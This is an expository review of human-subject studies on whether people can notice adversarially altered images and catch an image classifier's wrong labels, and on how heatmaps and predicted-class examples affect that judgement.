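People can usually recognise something familiar even when it has been visibly altered. Harding, Rajivan and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, tested this with handwritten digits in two experiments, each with 300 online participants. The researchers told participants only that the pictures would show numbers. Participants named single digits, said whether two pictures showed the same digit, and rated the similarity of two pictures from 0 to 10, with no time limit.

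The first experiment used a targeted attack that makes large changes to a few well-chosen pixels. The second used an untargeted attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Name an unaltered digit | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Name an altered digit | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Say that an altered digit and its original are the same digit | 97.9% | 95.0% |
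| Say that an altered digit differs from a digit of the class the network chose | 99.7% | 94.8% |

Harding and colleagues picked the most heavily altered digits available, so these figures are weak evidence about faint attacks. If a pixel that goes from black to white counts as 1, the total change per picture averaged 54 in the first experiment and 296 in the second. Each picture has 784 pixels, so in the second experiment the average pixel moved by 0.38 of the full range from black to white. A limit of 16 out of 255 brightness levels allows each pixel to move by only 0.06. People still named more than four fifths of these digits correctly.

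Harding and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks interfere more with human perception than targeted ones. Their comparison can't establish this, because the untargeted attack also changed the images more than five times as much, which they mention as a possible reason for the difference.

The similarity ratings show that participants noticed alterations that did not mislead them. In the first experiment, the rated similarity between an altered digit and its original fell by about one point for every 50 units of change, but the amount of change did not significantly predict how often people named a digit correctly or matched it to its original. (Harding and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for the untargeted attack, because its changes were all of similar size.) Correct naming is therefore poor evidence that an alteration is invisible, though researchers have sometimes treated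 it as such.

Adversarial images can mislead people who see them only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes: dog or cat, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. To make the attack more likely to work on people, the researchers targeted ten networks at once, added a layer that imitates the blur of the human eye, and kept only the pictures that fooled all ten. The changes were visible, but the researchers judged that they would not affect how a person with enough time would classify the pictures.

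Most participants did worse on attacked pictures than on clean ones: 29 of 35 with dogs and cats, 19 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 with the vegetables. Any noise might have that effect, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same alterations turned upside down, which kept their strength but meant they no longer lined up with the picture. Most participants did worse when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down (22, 16 and 23 people in the three groups). In another test, the picture belonged to neither of the two classes people could choose from, and more than half the time they chose the class the attack targeted.

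The alterations affected people much less than machines. People's accuracy fell by less than 10 percent, according to a later paper by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* A network that was not used to design the attack got only 9 to 13 percent of the attacked pictures right, compared with 85 to 93 percent when the alterations were applied upside down.

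Elsayed and colleagues report that the effect generally disappears when people have time to look, but their evidence is informal, consisting of their own inspection of the pictures and an email survey of 13 participants about one picture of a spider. They also show a cat that looks like a dog no matter how long one looks at it. A reviewer who has a few seconds for each picture is probably safe from most such illusions, but someone who skims hundreds of thumbnails may be easier to fool.

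Both experiments used classes that their participants knew. Elsayed and colleagues merged ImageNet's dog breeds into a single class because they doubted that typical people could identify breeds such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever. When the near-miss label is another breed, a person may therefore fail to identify the dog's breed even in the unaltered photograph.

### Guessing the machine's label

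People might be able to anticipate errors if they could sense which wrong label an attack produces. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran eight experiments with 1,800 people to test whether they can. In seven of the experiments, participants predicted the machine's label, and in the other they labelled the pictures themselves.

Five of the experiments used "fooling images", which are meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as an object. These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they have no true class to hide. The other three used altered versions of recognisable things: handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with an altered surface.

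In each experiment, between 81 and 98 percent of participants beat chance, and Zhou and Firestone emphasised this figure. Dujmović and colleagues objected that it is a poor measure of how often people agree with the network. When people chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, chance was one match, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing, even with 46 misses. The method also counted half of those with exactly one match, so about 45 percent of blindfolded participants would "agree" with the network. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half the images. The table shows the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the original data.

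| Pictures | Participants chose between | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images | Machine's label and a random label | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | Machine's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned fooling images | 48 labels, giving their own answer | 10.0% | 2.1% |
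| Fooling images like television static | Eight images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | The nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner | Machine's label and a random label | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface | Machine's label and a random label | 59.6% | 50% |

People did beat chance on average, and the disagreement is about why. Dujmović and colleagues argue that participants matched superficial features, such as colour or curvature, to whichever option fitted best. They tested this with ten of the patterned images, giving participants four options for each. One image, which the network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. Some participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels, while others chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a similar shape. Across the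 ten images, participants agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time on average when the other options were random and 28.5 percent when they were similar. Chance was 25 percent. The network, choosing from all 1,000 classes, was more than 99 percent confident in its label.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which images were used. When Dujmović and colleagues swapped in other fooling images that the network assigned to the same classes just as confidently, agreement could fall below chance. In a further experiment with newly generated static-like images, agreement was at chance. Even when at least nine out of ten networks gave an image the same label, people who had similar-looking options chose that label slightly less often than chance. In a shorter reply, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), the same researchers had found that participants' stated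 confidence was far below the network's.

Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this objection, so they had people pick between the machine's first- and second-ranked labels. For a golden blob, for example, the options were "bagel" and "pretzel". People's agreement with the machine fell from 74 to 62 percent but stayed above chance. Dujmović and colleagues answer that a network this confident in its first choice has very little confidence in its second, so the second-ranked label need not be the hardest alternative for a person.

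On either account, people guess worse when the options resemble each other, as they always do in a near miss. Faint attacks give people even fewer clues. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon", because the attack changes each pixel very slightly. Their photographs with noise in a corner were easier, perhaps because the noise sometimes looks like a miniature picture of the target class.

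Later work suggests that faint alterations do contain something people could recognise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that when researchers attack one picture using many networks and average the resulting alterations, recognisable features emerge, including contours. These features are of little practical use to a reviewer, who sees only one altered picture, with the pattern hidden in the photograph.

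### Realising that the label is wrong

People often assume that a model classifies images the way they do. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) call this *belief projection* in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Their participants predicted which of two labels a model would give to each of a series of unaltered ImageNet photographs. A person who recognised every picture and assumed that the model did too would predict all of its correct labels and none of its errors. Participants given no explanation came fairly close to that pattern, predicting 85 percent of the correct labels but only 33 percent of the errors.

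Participants predicted the model's correct labels better, and its errors worse, when the pair of classes was more familiar. Seven raters had judged familiarity by saying, for each pair, whether they could match pictures to the right names. Apparently participants worked out what the picture showed, found it easy, and expected the model to get it right too.

Yang and colleagues did not test attacked images, but belief projection should mislead people most when an image has been attacked. The altered husky looks like the original, so a person who recognises it has no reason to expect the model to fail. People get a little more warning of natural errors, because the pictures that a model mislabels also tend to be harder for people. In another survey by Nanda and colleagues, people who saw unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures for one second correctly named 90.7 percent of those the model had labelled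 correctly and 85.0 percent of those it had mislabelled. An attacker can start with an easy picture that the model labels correctly, and the altered version will still look easy.

Unlike these participants, a reviewer can see the label and doesn't have to guess it. Belief projection may still make the reviewer check less carefully, but seeing "teapot" beside a picture of a dog is enough to show that the model got it wrong. Familiarity with the subject then helps. In Yang and colleagues' example, someone who can easily tell Yorkshire terriers from silky terriers will expect the model to manage it too, and so will fail to predict a mix-up. The same person would have little trouble rejecting the wrong breed once they saw it written down. Someone who can't tell the terriers apart may be more willing to believe that the model has made a mistake, but won't know on which pictures.

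When the wrong label is a near miss, such as a similar breed of dog, even the label doesn't make people suspicious. The remaining useful cue is a mismatch between the dog's details and the breed on the label.

People are good at spotting a mismatch between an image and its label when they know the classes. When Harding and colleagues showed a heavily altered digit beside a normal digit of the class the network had chosen, participants almost always said that the two were different. Almost everyone knows how a 4 differs from a 9, but far fewer people know that malamutes have brown eyes, while huskies' eyes may be blue. A reviewer who knows this can reject the label "malamute" for a blue-eyed dog without noticing anything odd about the pixels, but a reviewer who doesn't know it and sees only the label and the model's confidence has nothing to compare the dog with.

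## Do heatmaps help people judge a label?

If a reviewer doesn't know the breeds, a heatmap gives them nothing to compare the dog with. It may draw their attention to a detail they had overlooked, but they still have to work out what the detail means.

### How Grad-CAM and LIME make a heatmap

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found that 57 percent used a method called Grad-CAM. It relies on information from inside the network. The last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-101 produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels there are 2,048 of them, each with 7 by 7 cells. Each feature map responds to a particular kind of pattern, perhaps fur or a pointed shape, and its values are highest where that pattern appears. To make a heatmap for the label "malamute", a program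 takes these steps:

1. Run the picture through the network and record the feature maps.
2. Compute the gradient of the malamute score with respect to every cell of every feature map. This measures how much the score would rise if the cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradient over the 49 cells of each feature map. The average is that feature map's weight, which is positive if its pattern counts towards "malamute" and negative if it counts against.
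4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, which gives a single grid of 7 by 7 cells.
5. Set negative values to zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and colour it.

As a formula, the heat in the cell at row i and column j is

max(0, Σ α_k · A_k(i, j))

where A_k is one of the feature maps, α_k is its weight, and the sum runs over all of them. The result is coarse. Each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, so a dog's face 64 pixels wide fills about four cells, and the heatmap can't separate the eyes from the muzzle.

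LIME, which about a tenth of the studies used, needs no access to the inside of the network. It hides parts of the picture and records how the output changes. Stock and Cisse describe how this works for images. The program divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It makes many copies of the picture (Stock and Cisse used 1,000), hides a random selection of patches in each, and runs every copy through the classifier. Then it fits a simple formula to the results:

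probability of "malamute" ≈ w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d

Each s is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if hidden. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit, and only a limited number of patches can have nonzero weights. If the patch over the dog's face has a weight of 0.3, revealing it raises the malamute probability by about 30 percentage points. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest positive weights, sometimes with the rest of the picture blanked out.

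### Why two breeds can have the same heatmap

Both methods explain one class at a time, so a developer can also make a heatmap for a class that the model didn't choose. For two breeds of dog, the heatmaps will tend to look alike, because the evidence for either breed lies on the same dog.

In a ResNet, the arithmetic is simple enough to show how this happens. To score a class, the network averages each feature map over its cells, multiplies the averages by that class's weights and adds them up. Grad-CAM recovers the same weights, apart from a constant factor. Before it removes negative values, its grid is therefore the class's score broken down by location. In an invented example, three regions of a photograph might contribute these amounts:

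| Region | Husky | Malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Chest | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 9.9 |

The network labels the dog "malamute". However, display software normally rescales each heatmap so that its hottest region gets the strongest colour. Both heatmaps then have a value of 1 on the face, 0.5 on the chest and 0 on the snow. They are identical, because the rescaling has removed the 10 percent difference that decided the label. (Subtracting one grid from the other before rescaling would preserve it, which is the idea behind some contrastive heatmaps.)

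Real heatmaps for two breeds rarely match this exactly, but they would still differ only in location. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as knowing "where" without knowing "what". If a heatmap highlights a dog's ears, the viewer doesn't learn whether the model responded to their pointed shape, their narrow base, or something else.

Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people predict a model's labels, using 1,150 online participants and unattacked images. Participants studied a model's labels for 15 pictures in three rounds of five, with or without heatmaps. After each round, they predicted its labels for seven new pictures without heatmaps. One of the three models told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't distinguish by overall shape.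 The third was an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds for two of the six heatmap methods. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over several noisy copies of the picture.

| Classes | No heatmap | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
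| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 74.0% |
| Two leaf families | 75.2% | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 53.7% | 55.6% |

Heatmaps helped most with the huskies and wolves, where the model relied on one part of the image, the background, instead of the animal. SmoothGrad also helped with the leaves, probably by drawing attention to veins and leaf edges that a novice would ignore. Grad-CAM's smaller gain there was not statistically significant. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. The model's errors alone can't explain this, because half the labels were wrong in the husky test too, but those errors followed a rule that a heatmap could show.

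Colin and colleagues also measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar they were, the less the heatmaps helped. Three pairs of classes are too few to rule out other explanations, but the result fits the distinction between "where" and "what". The result for leaves suggests that a heatmap can help with lookalike classes if the distinguishing feature is confined to one part of the image, unlike a malamute's heavier build.

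### An experiment with attacked images

Few researchers have shown people explanations of attacked images. Stock and Cisse did so with photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. They attacked a ResNet-101 with an untargeted, iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, using at most ten steps of 0.001 each. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each value changed by at most about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. The attack cut the network's accuracy from 77.31 percent to 7.96 percent.

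The raters were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five of them judged each picture, answering yes or no to whether the network's label was relevant to it. They saw the whole altered picture in one version of the test and only the eight patches that LIME ranked as most important in the other. The two versions ran three days apart to limit the influence of memory. Agreement with the network's label rose from 22.01 percent with the whole picture to 30.80 percent with the patches.

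Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations "mitigate" the effect of adversarial examples for the user. In their view, a person who sees which parts of the picture support the label will find the error more understandable. That could help someone trying to understand the model. But a reviewer's job is to reject wrong labels, and by the same figures, the share of errors caught fell from about 78 to 69 percent.

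Whether the extra agreement was harmful depends on the picture, because some pictures did contain the predicted object. In one, LIME's patches revealed a tripod that most raters had apparently missed in the full picture, so accepting "tripod" was reasonable. In others, the patches looked like something else without the rest of the picture, which made the labels "torch" and "honeycomb" seem plausible. Without a count of each kind, we can't tell whether the rise of 8.8 percentage points was mostly helpful or mostly harmful.

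Some of the agreement may also come from errors the network made before any attack. When Stock and Cisse counted a label as accepted only if at least four of the five raters said yes, acceptance of wrong labels rose from about 17 to 23 percent, as calculated from their error rates. Those rates include these earlier errors. In a separate test on unaltered photographs, raters accepted 58 percent of the same network's errors by this rule, often because the picture contained several objects and ImageNet labels only one.

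A more serious problem is that the explanation replaced the picture. LIME selects the patches that support the wrong label, and blanking out the rest removes much of the evidence for the true class. Raters might have accepted the wrong label more often because they could see less. A heatmap laid over the full picture would keep that evidence visible, so its effect could be smaller. Showing other raters eight random patches, or the LIME patches outlined on the whole picture, would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of hiding the rest of the picture.

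The figures also cover only wrong labels, so they can't be used to calculate a false-rejection rate or d′, which measures how well people tell wrong labels from right ones. Suppose raters who saw the whole picture would have rejected 20 percent of correct labels. Raters who saw the patches caught fewer wrong labels, so their d′ would have been the same only if they rejected about 13 percent of correct labels. A higher rate would mean the patches made people worse at judging labels, and a lower rate would mean they made people better at it, even though they accepted more wrong labels.

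### Can people tell right labels from wrong ones by the heatmap?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested people on both right and wrong labels, using unattacked photographs. In one task, participants saw a photograph with a heatmap for the model's label and said whether they thought the label was correct. *HIVE* hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the heatmap rather than their own knowledge. The photographs came from ImageNet or from a collection of 200 bird species, which most people can't tell apart.

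Some participants saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Others saw heatmaps from BagNet, a classifier that scores small regions of the picture separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows what each region contributed to the total. Each row of the table is based on 50 people, and d′ is calculated from the two percentages beside it.

| Heatmap | Pictures | Right labels believed | Wrong labels believed | d′ |
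|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong labels in every case. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the experiment can't show that the heatmaps caused it. It had no group without heatmaps, because with the class names hidden, those participants would have had nothing to judge. Real reviewers also see the class name, and would reject "teapot" for a bird whatever the heatmap looked like. The low d′ values do show that people can learn little from the heatmap alone about whether a label is right.

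In another task, participants saw heatmaps for four unnamed candidate classes and picked the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of bird images, they succeeded 71.2 percent of the time when the model's label was right. When it was wrong, they succeeded 26.4 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Participants asked to pick the model's predicted class on those same errors succeeded 53.6 percent of the time. When the model was wrong, then, the heatmaps helped people identify its prediction much more than the true class.

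On birds, participants identified the class BagNet had predicted only 50.4 percent of the time when the prediction was right and 30.0 percent when it was wrong, even though that class always has the most strongly coloured heatmap overall. Kim and colleagues infer that BagNet's heatmaps for the leading classes look alike to people, as they do in the husky example.

Software might find information in a heatmap that people miss. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using unattacked chest X-rays and over 300,000 decisions from each of two networks. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on a relevant region of the chest, then added this measure to an error detector that used the model's confidence. They scored the detector by how often it ranked a random error as more suspicious than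 a random correct decision, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the heatmap measure never raised the score by more than 0.011. For one network, concentrated heatmaps were associated with correct decisions at one hospital and with errors at another.

Chapagai and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's confidence instead. This may not work for attacked images, because an attack that continues after the label changes can make the model's confidence in the wrong class very high.

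### Can people foresee errors with a heatmap?

Even when a heatmap doesn't expose a particular error, people might still learn from it how the model works, and so know when to be suspicious. Researchers have tested this with the prediction task and variations on it.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 unattacked photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones that showed the network's successes and failures. Half of the participants saw heatmaps on these examples, but nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they were judging. The heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions from 55.1 to 60.7 percent, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

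Participants still had trouble mainly with the network's errors. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4 percent of its correct detections, but did worse than guessing on both its false detections and its misses. They expected the network to be right on 67.3 percent of the photographs, but it was right on only 42.9 percent. This resembles what Yang and colleagues called belief projection, in which people assume that the pictures they find easy are also easy for a model.

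The heatmaps also changed what participants paid attention to. When asked what the network responded to, participants who had seen heatmaps named things a heatmap can mark, such as legs or an outline, in 83.9 percent of their answers, compared with 54.6 percent for those who had not. Those who had seen heatmaps also mentioned colour and background less. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may distract people from properties of the whole picture, such as contrast, that can also cause errors. The same limitation applies to an attack that changes every pixel slightly.

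*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) found that heatmaps made people worse at predicting a classifier's wrong label. The 150 online workers saw unattacked ImageNet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. They knew the true label and that the classifier had got it wrong, and they had to pick its wrong label from five options, four of which were random. Some workers also saw five heatmaps from three different methods.

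In an experiment on 200 photographs with separate groups of workers, accuracy was 73 percent without heatmaps and 63 percent with them. An earlier experiment, with less control over who took part, found a similar drop, from 81 to 73 percent. Shen and Huang sorted the errors by their apparent cause:

| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | No heatmaps | Heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two classes look similar | 112 | 84% | 66% |
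| The model relied on the scene | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The model used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The model named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |

The remaining six photographs had faulty ImageNet labels. The drops in the first two rows were statistically significant, and the small gains in the other two were not. More than half of the errors were confusions between similar-looking classes, and these confusions also account for most of the overall loss.

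The random options probably made near misses easy to guess. If the true label is "husky" and the options are "malamute" and four unrelated labels, anyone can pick "malamute" without help, so a heatmap can only distract them. Shen and Huang suggest other causes, including heatmaps that are less reliable when the classifier fails. These workers never had to detect an error, so their results don't show that heatmaps would make a reviewer miss one.

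One possible defence of heatmaps is that current methods are too crude and better ones would help. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested this with a synthetic "oracle" heatmap designed to point to the right answer. In one task, 43 people with experience of machine learning decided which of two models was more likely to classify a picture correctly. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's output. The pictures were not adversarial.

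In the task of choosing between models, the oracle's highlighting always revealed the answer to anyone who worked out its rules. People who had it throughout scored 75.6 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for people with no heatmap. On the blurring task, the scores were 68.1 and 56.9 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with seven groups of about six people each, the study could easily have missed a real gain of ten points. The participants' written answers are more informative, because they show that people interpreted the oracle in widely different ways. A heatmap that contains the answer is of little use to people who don't know how to read it, such as the participant who decided that a model looked for "long horizontal smears".

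### The pattern across 68 studies

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of those 47, 55 percent showed a benefit, 70 percent showed no effect and 30 percent showed harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because heatmaps can help in one condition of a study and harm in another. They count strong and weak evidence equally, and only about half of all the studies reported any statistical analysis. Müller therefore emphasizes when heatmaps helped more than how often.

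Heatmaps helped most when the task was to find out whether a model relied on something it shouldn't, such as the background. They rarely helped when people had to classify the picture themselves, whether the classes were everyday objects or similar species. Müller explains this much as Colin and colleagues do, arguing that a heatmap is useful if knowing which parts of the picture the model used is enough to answer the question.

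The results also depended on whether the model was right. In tasks about the model, such as predicting its output, heatmaps tended to help more when the model was wrong, but in tasks about the picture they helped only when it was right. For example, heatmaps helped doctors find a disease that was present, but also led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. A reviewer who becomes more accurate on correct labels and less accurate on wrong ones may just be agreeing with the model more often, which changes the criterion but not d′.

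A more sensible-looking heatmap doesn't necessarily solve this. Müller cites a study in which well-placed, easily understood heatmaps led people to agree with the model whether or not it was right. This is a particular danger with near misses, because the heatmap for "malamute" on an altered husky will probably highlight the dog's face, which is where a careful person would look.

Heatmaps helped people learn to tell similar categories apart. In the studies that Müller cites, learners received heatmaps as feedback during training and then classified new pictures more accurately. Those heatmaps came from correct classifications, however, and a reviewer doesn't know which labels are correct. Heatmaps also did worse than other explanations, including example images, in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them. Müller cautions that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method.

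### Trust is not the same as catching errors

Researchers often evaluate heatmaps by asking people what they think of them instead of testing what people can do with them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated heatmaps from three versions of a classifier for small pictures of clothing and everyday objects. One version had ordinary training, one had adversarial training (the standard defence against attacks), and one combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps. The students rated the heatmaps from 1 to 5 on whether they gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they made the student trust the decision.

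| Training | Sufficient information | Trust in the label | Preferred heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students described the ordinary model's heatmaps as noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object. But they did not have to tell right labels from wrong ones, so the study doesn't show whether higher trust would make a reviewer more accurate or more likely to accept wrong labels.

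The students put more trust in models that made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered pictures. The ordinary model was right about 90 percent of the time on these pictures, and the two adversarially trained versions about 80 percent. On attacked pictures, the adversarially trained versions were more accurate. For the everyday objects, the ordinary model labelled only 4.8 percent of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 53.9 percent for the smoothed version. Even then, nearly half of the labels that came with the students' favourite kind of heatmap would have been wrong.

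## Do examples of the predicted class help more than heatmaps?

If a model labels a dog a malamute, photographs of malamutes give the reviewer something to compare it with, which a heatmap does not. The comparison is more likely to expose a wrong label when the predicted class differs greatly from the true one. In 2021, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested both aids on attacked and unaltered images. Predicted-class examples did best on ImageNet's mixture of animals and objects, but on dog breeds people caught more errors with no visual aid.

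### Attacked and unaltered photographs in one test

The study had 320 lay participants, of whom 161 judged ImageNet photographs and 159 judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds. Each participant saw a photograph, a label from a ResNet-34 classifier and the classifier's confidence, then agreed or disagreed with the label. There were five groups for each dataset. One saw only this information, three also saw a heatmap, made with a different method for each group, and the fifth also saw the three training images of the predicted class that were nearest to the photograph.

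Grad-CAM, the first of the three heatmap methods, tends to highlight a broad area. Extremal Perturbation looks for a small region that most supports the label, so its highlights are narrow. The third method, a salient-object map, marks whichever object stands out in the picture and ignores the classifier. It is a useful control because any help it gives people can't come from information about the model's decision.

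Participants practised on five photographs with feedback, then judged 40 without feedback, ten of which were attention checks. Before judging each of the 40, everyone read a definition of the predicted class and saw three sample images of it, so even the group given only confidence saw some examples. The examples group saw three more, which the system had picked for their closeness to the photograph. The study therefore tests the effect of adding the nearest examples to ordinary ones, and can't show how examples affect people who would otherwise see none.

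Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen used 450 photographs from each collection: 150 unaltered ones that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 unaltered ones it had labelled wrongly, and 150 adversarial examples, all with wrong labels. They made the adversarial examples by projected gradient descent, with changes limited to 16 brightness levels out of 255. Each participant judged a random mixture and didn't know that some photographs were adversarial. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected everything would have scored about 67 percent. Every group did worse than that on dogs, averaging between 57 and 62 percent.

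### How many attacked images people caught

The table gives the error-catching rate for attacked photographs.

| Aid | Attacked ImageNet images | Attacked dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 71% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 70% | 65% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 75% | 59% |
| Salient-object map | 72% | 67% |
| Three nearest examples | 75% | 58% |

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen report 75.07 percent accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs for people shown examples, about 4 points higher than for people shown confidence alone. The other figures are calculated from each group's accuracy on all photographs and on unaltered ones, assuming that a third of its trials used attacked photographs, and could be off by a point or so. The same calculation gives 75.1 percent for examples on ImageNet, which agrees with the published figure.

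On attacked ImageNet images, examples were only marginally ahead of the best heatmap. In significance tests that combined attacked and unaltered images, examples beat Grad-CAM and the salient-object map on ImageNet, but Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen report no significant advantage over confidence alone or Extremal Perturbation. On dogs, people with examples or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people with confidence alone.

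The individual pictures suggest why the two collections differ. One attack made the classifier label a bee eater "lorikeet". Both are colourful birds, but the examples showed the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern, which a bee eater doesn't have. Another attack made it label a barracouta, a long sea fish, "tench", and people could compare the skin of the two fish. When an attack changed a collie's label to "Shetland sheepdog", however, the examples showed dogs that looked almost the same as the collie. The heatmaps marked the collie's face, which also seemed a sensible basis for the label.

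People rejected wrong labels more often on attacked photographs of dogs than on unaltered ones that the classifier had mislabeled. When people saw only the classifier's confidence, they rejected about 68 percent of the wrong labels on attacked photographs and 41.7 percent of those on unaltered ones. One possible reason is that some attacked photographs had labels from outside the dog family, which anyone could reject. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen say they discarded photographs with such labels, but they give a count only for the unaltered ones, of which they removed 71, so it isn't certain that they applied the rule to the attacked ones too. All the attacked photographs they show are labeled as another breed.

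Even if every attack produced a breed label, that breed may have looked less like the pictured dog than in natural errors, which tend to occur on dogs that resemble the wrong breed. One attack changed a cocker spaniel's label to "Bedlington terrier", a curly-coated dog often likened to a lamb. The attack was also strong enough to leave faint noise, which may have made some participants suspicious. The study can't separate these explanations, but the gap is a reason not to use natural errors to estimate how often people would catch attacks.

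### Better judgement or more acceptance?

We can calculate d′ only for the unaltered photographs, half of which had correct labels and half wrong ones. The attacked images all had wrong labels, so they have no false-rejection rate.

| Collection and aid | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence alone | 60.8% | 14.4% | 1.34 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 59.4% | 10.9% | 1.47 |
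| ImageNet, Extremal Perturbation | 60.3% | 13.3% | 1.37 |
| ImageNet, salient-object map | 60.4% | 16.2% | 1.25 |
| ImageNet, three examples | 63.3% | 10.7% | 1.58 |
| Dogs, confidence alone | 41.7% | 24.9% | 0.47 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 39.5% | 22.2% | 0.50 |
| Dogs, Extremal Perturbation | 32.5% | 21.0% | 0.35 |
| Dogs, salient-object map | 46.2% | 28.8% | 0.46 |
| Dogs, three examples | 33.0% | 20.4% | 0.39 |

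On ImageNet, people with examples rejected more of the wrong labels and fewer of the right ones. On dog images, they rejected fewer of both. Their error-catching rate there fell by almost 9 points compared with confidence alone, but d′ fell by only 0.08, so most of the change came from people being more willing to accept labels.

Each percentage is based on roughly 300 judgements, and a difference of up to about 0.3 in d′ between two groups could be due to chance. The advantage of examples on ImageNet is 0.24, so it is plausible but not firmly established. People were already poor at telling right breeds from wrong ones, and there is no good evidence that examples made them worse.

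We can also roughly estimate d′ for attacked images. Because participants didn't know which photographs were attacked, we can combine each group's error-catching rate on attacked images with its false-rejection rate on unaltered ones. On ImageNet, d′ is about 1.6 with confidence alone and 1.9 with examples. On dogs, it is about 1.15 with confidence alone and 1.03 with examples. The fall from 68 to 58 percent in the share of attacked dog images caught therefore seems to be mainly due to people accepting labels more readily.

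The salient-object map had the opposite effect. On dog images, people who saw it caught more natural errors than any other group, but they also rejected more correct labels than any other group, and their d′ was almost the same as with confidence alone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen attribute this to the map's poor quality. It marked the dog's whole body or something irrelevant, and people who expected a more specific reason rejected the label. A study that measured only error-catching would have ranked this map as the best aid for dog images.

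Accuracy can mislead in the other direction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen estimated how each group would have scored if right and wrong labels had been as common as in the full Stanford Dogs collection. By that measure, the group shown examples scored highest, at 82.88 percent. It was the only group to beat the classifier working alone, which scored 81.14 percent by accepting its own label whenever its confidence was above one half.

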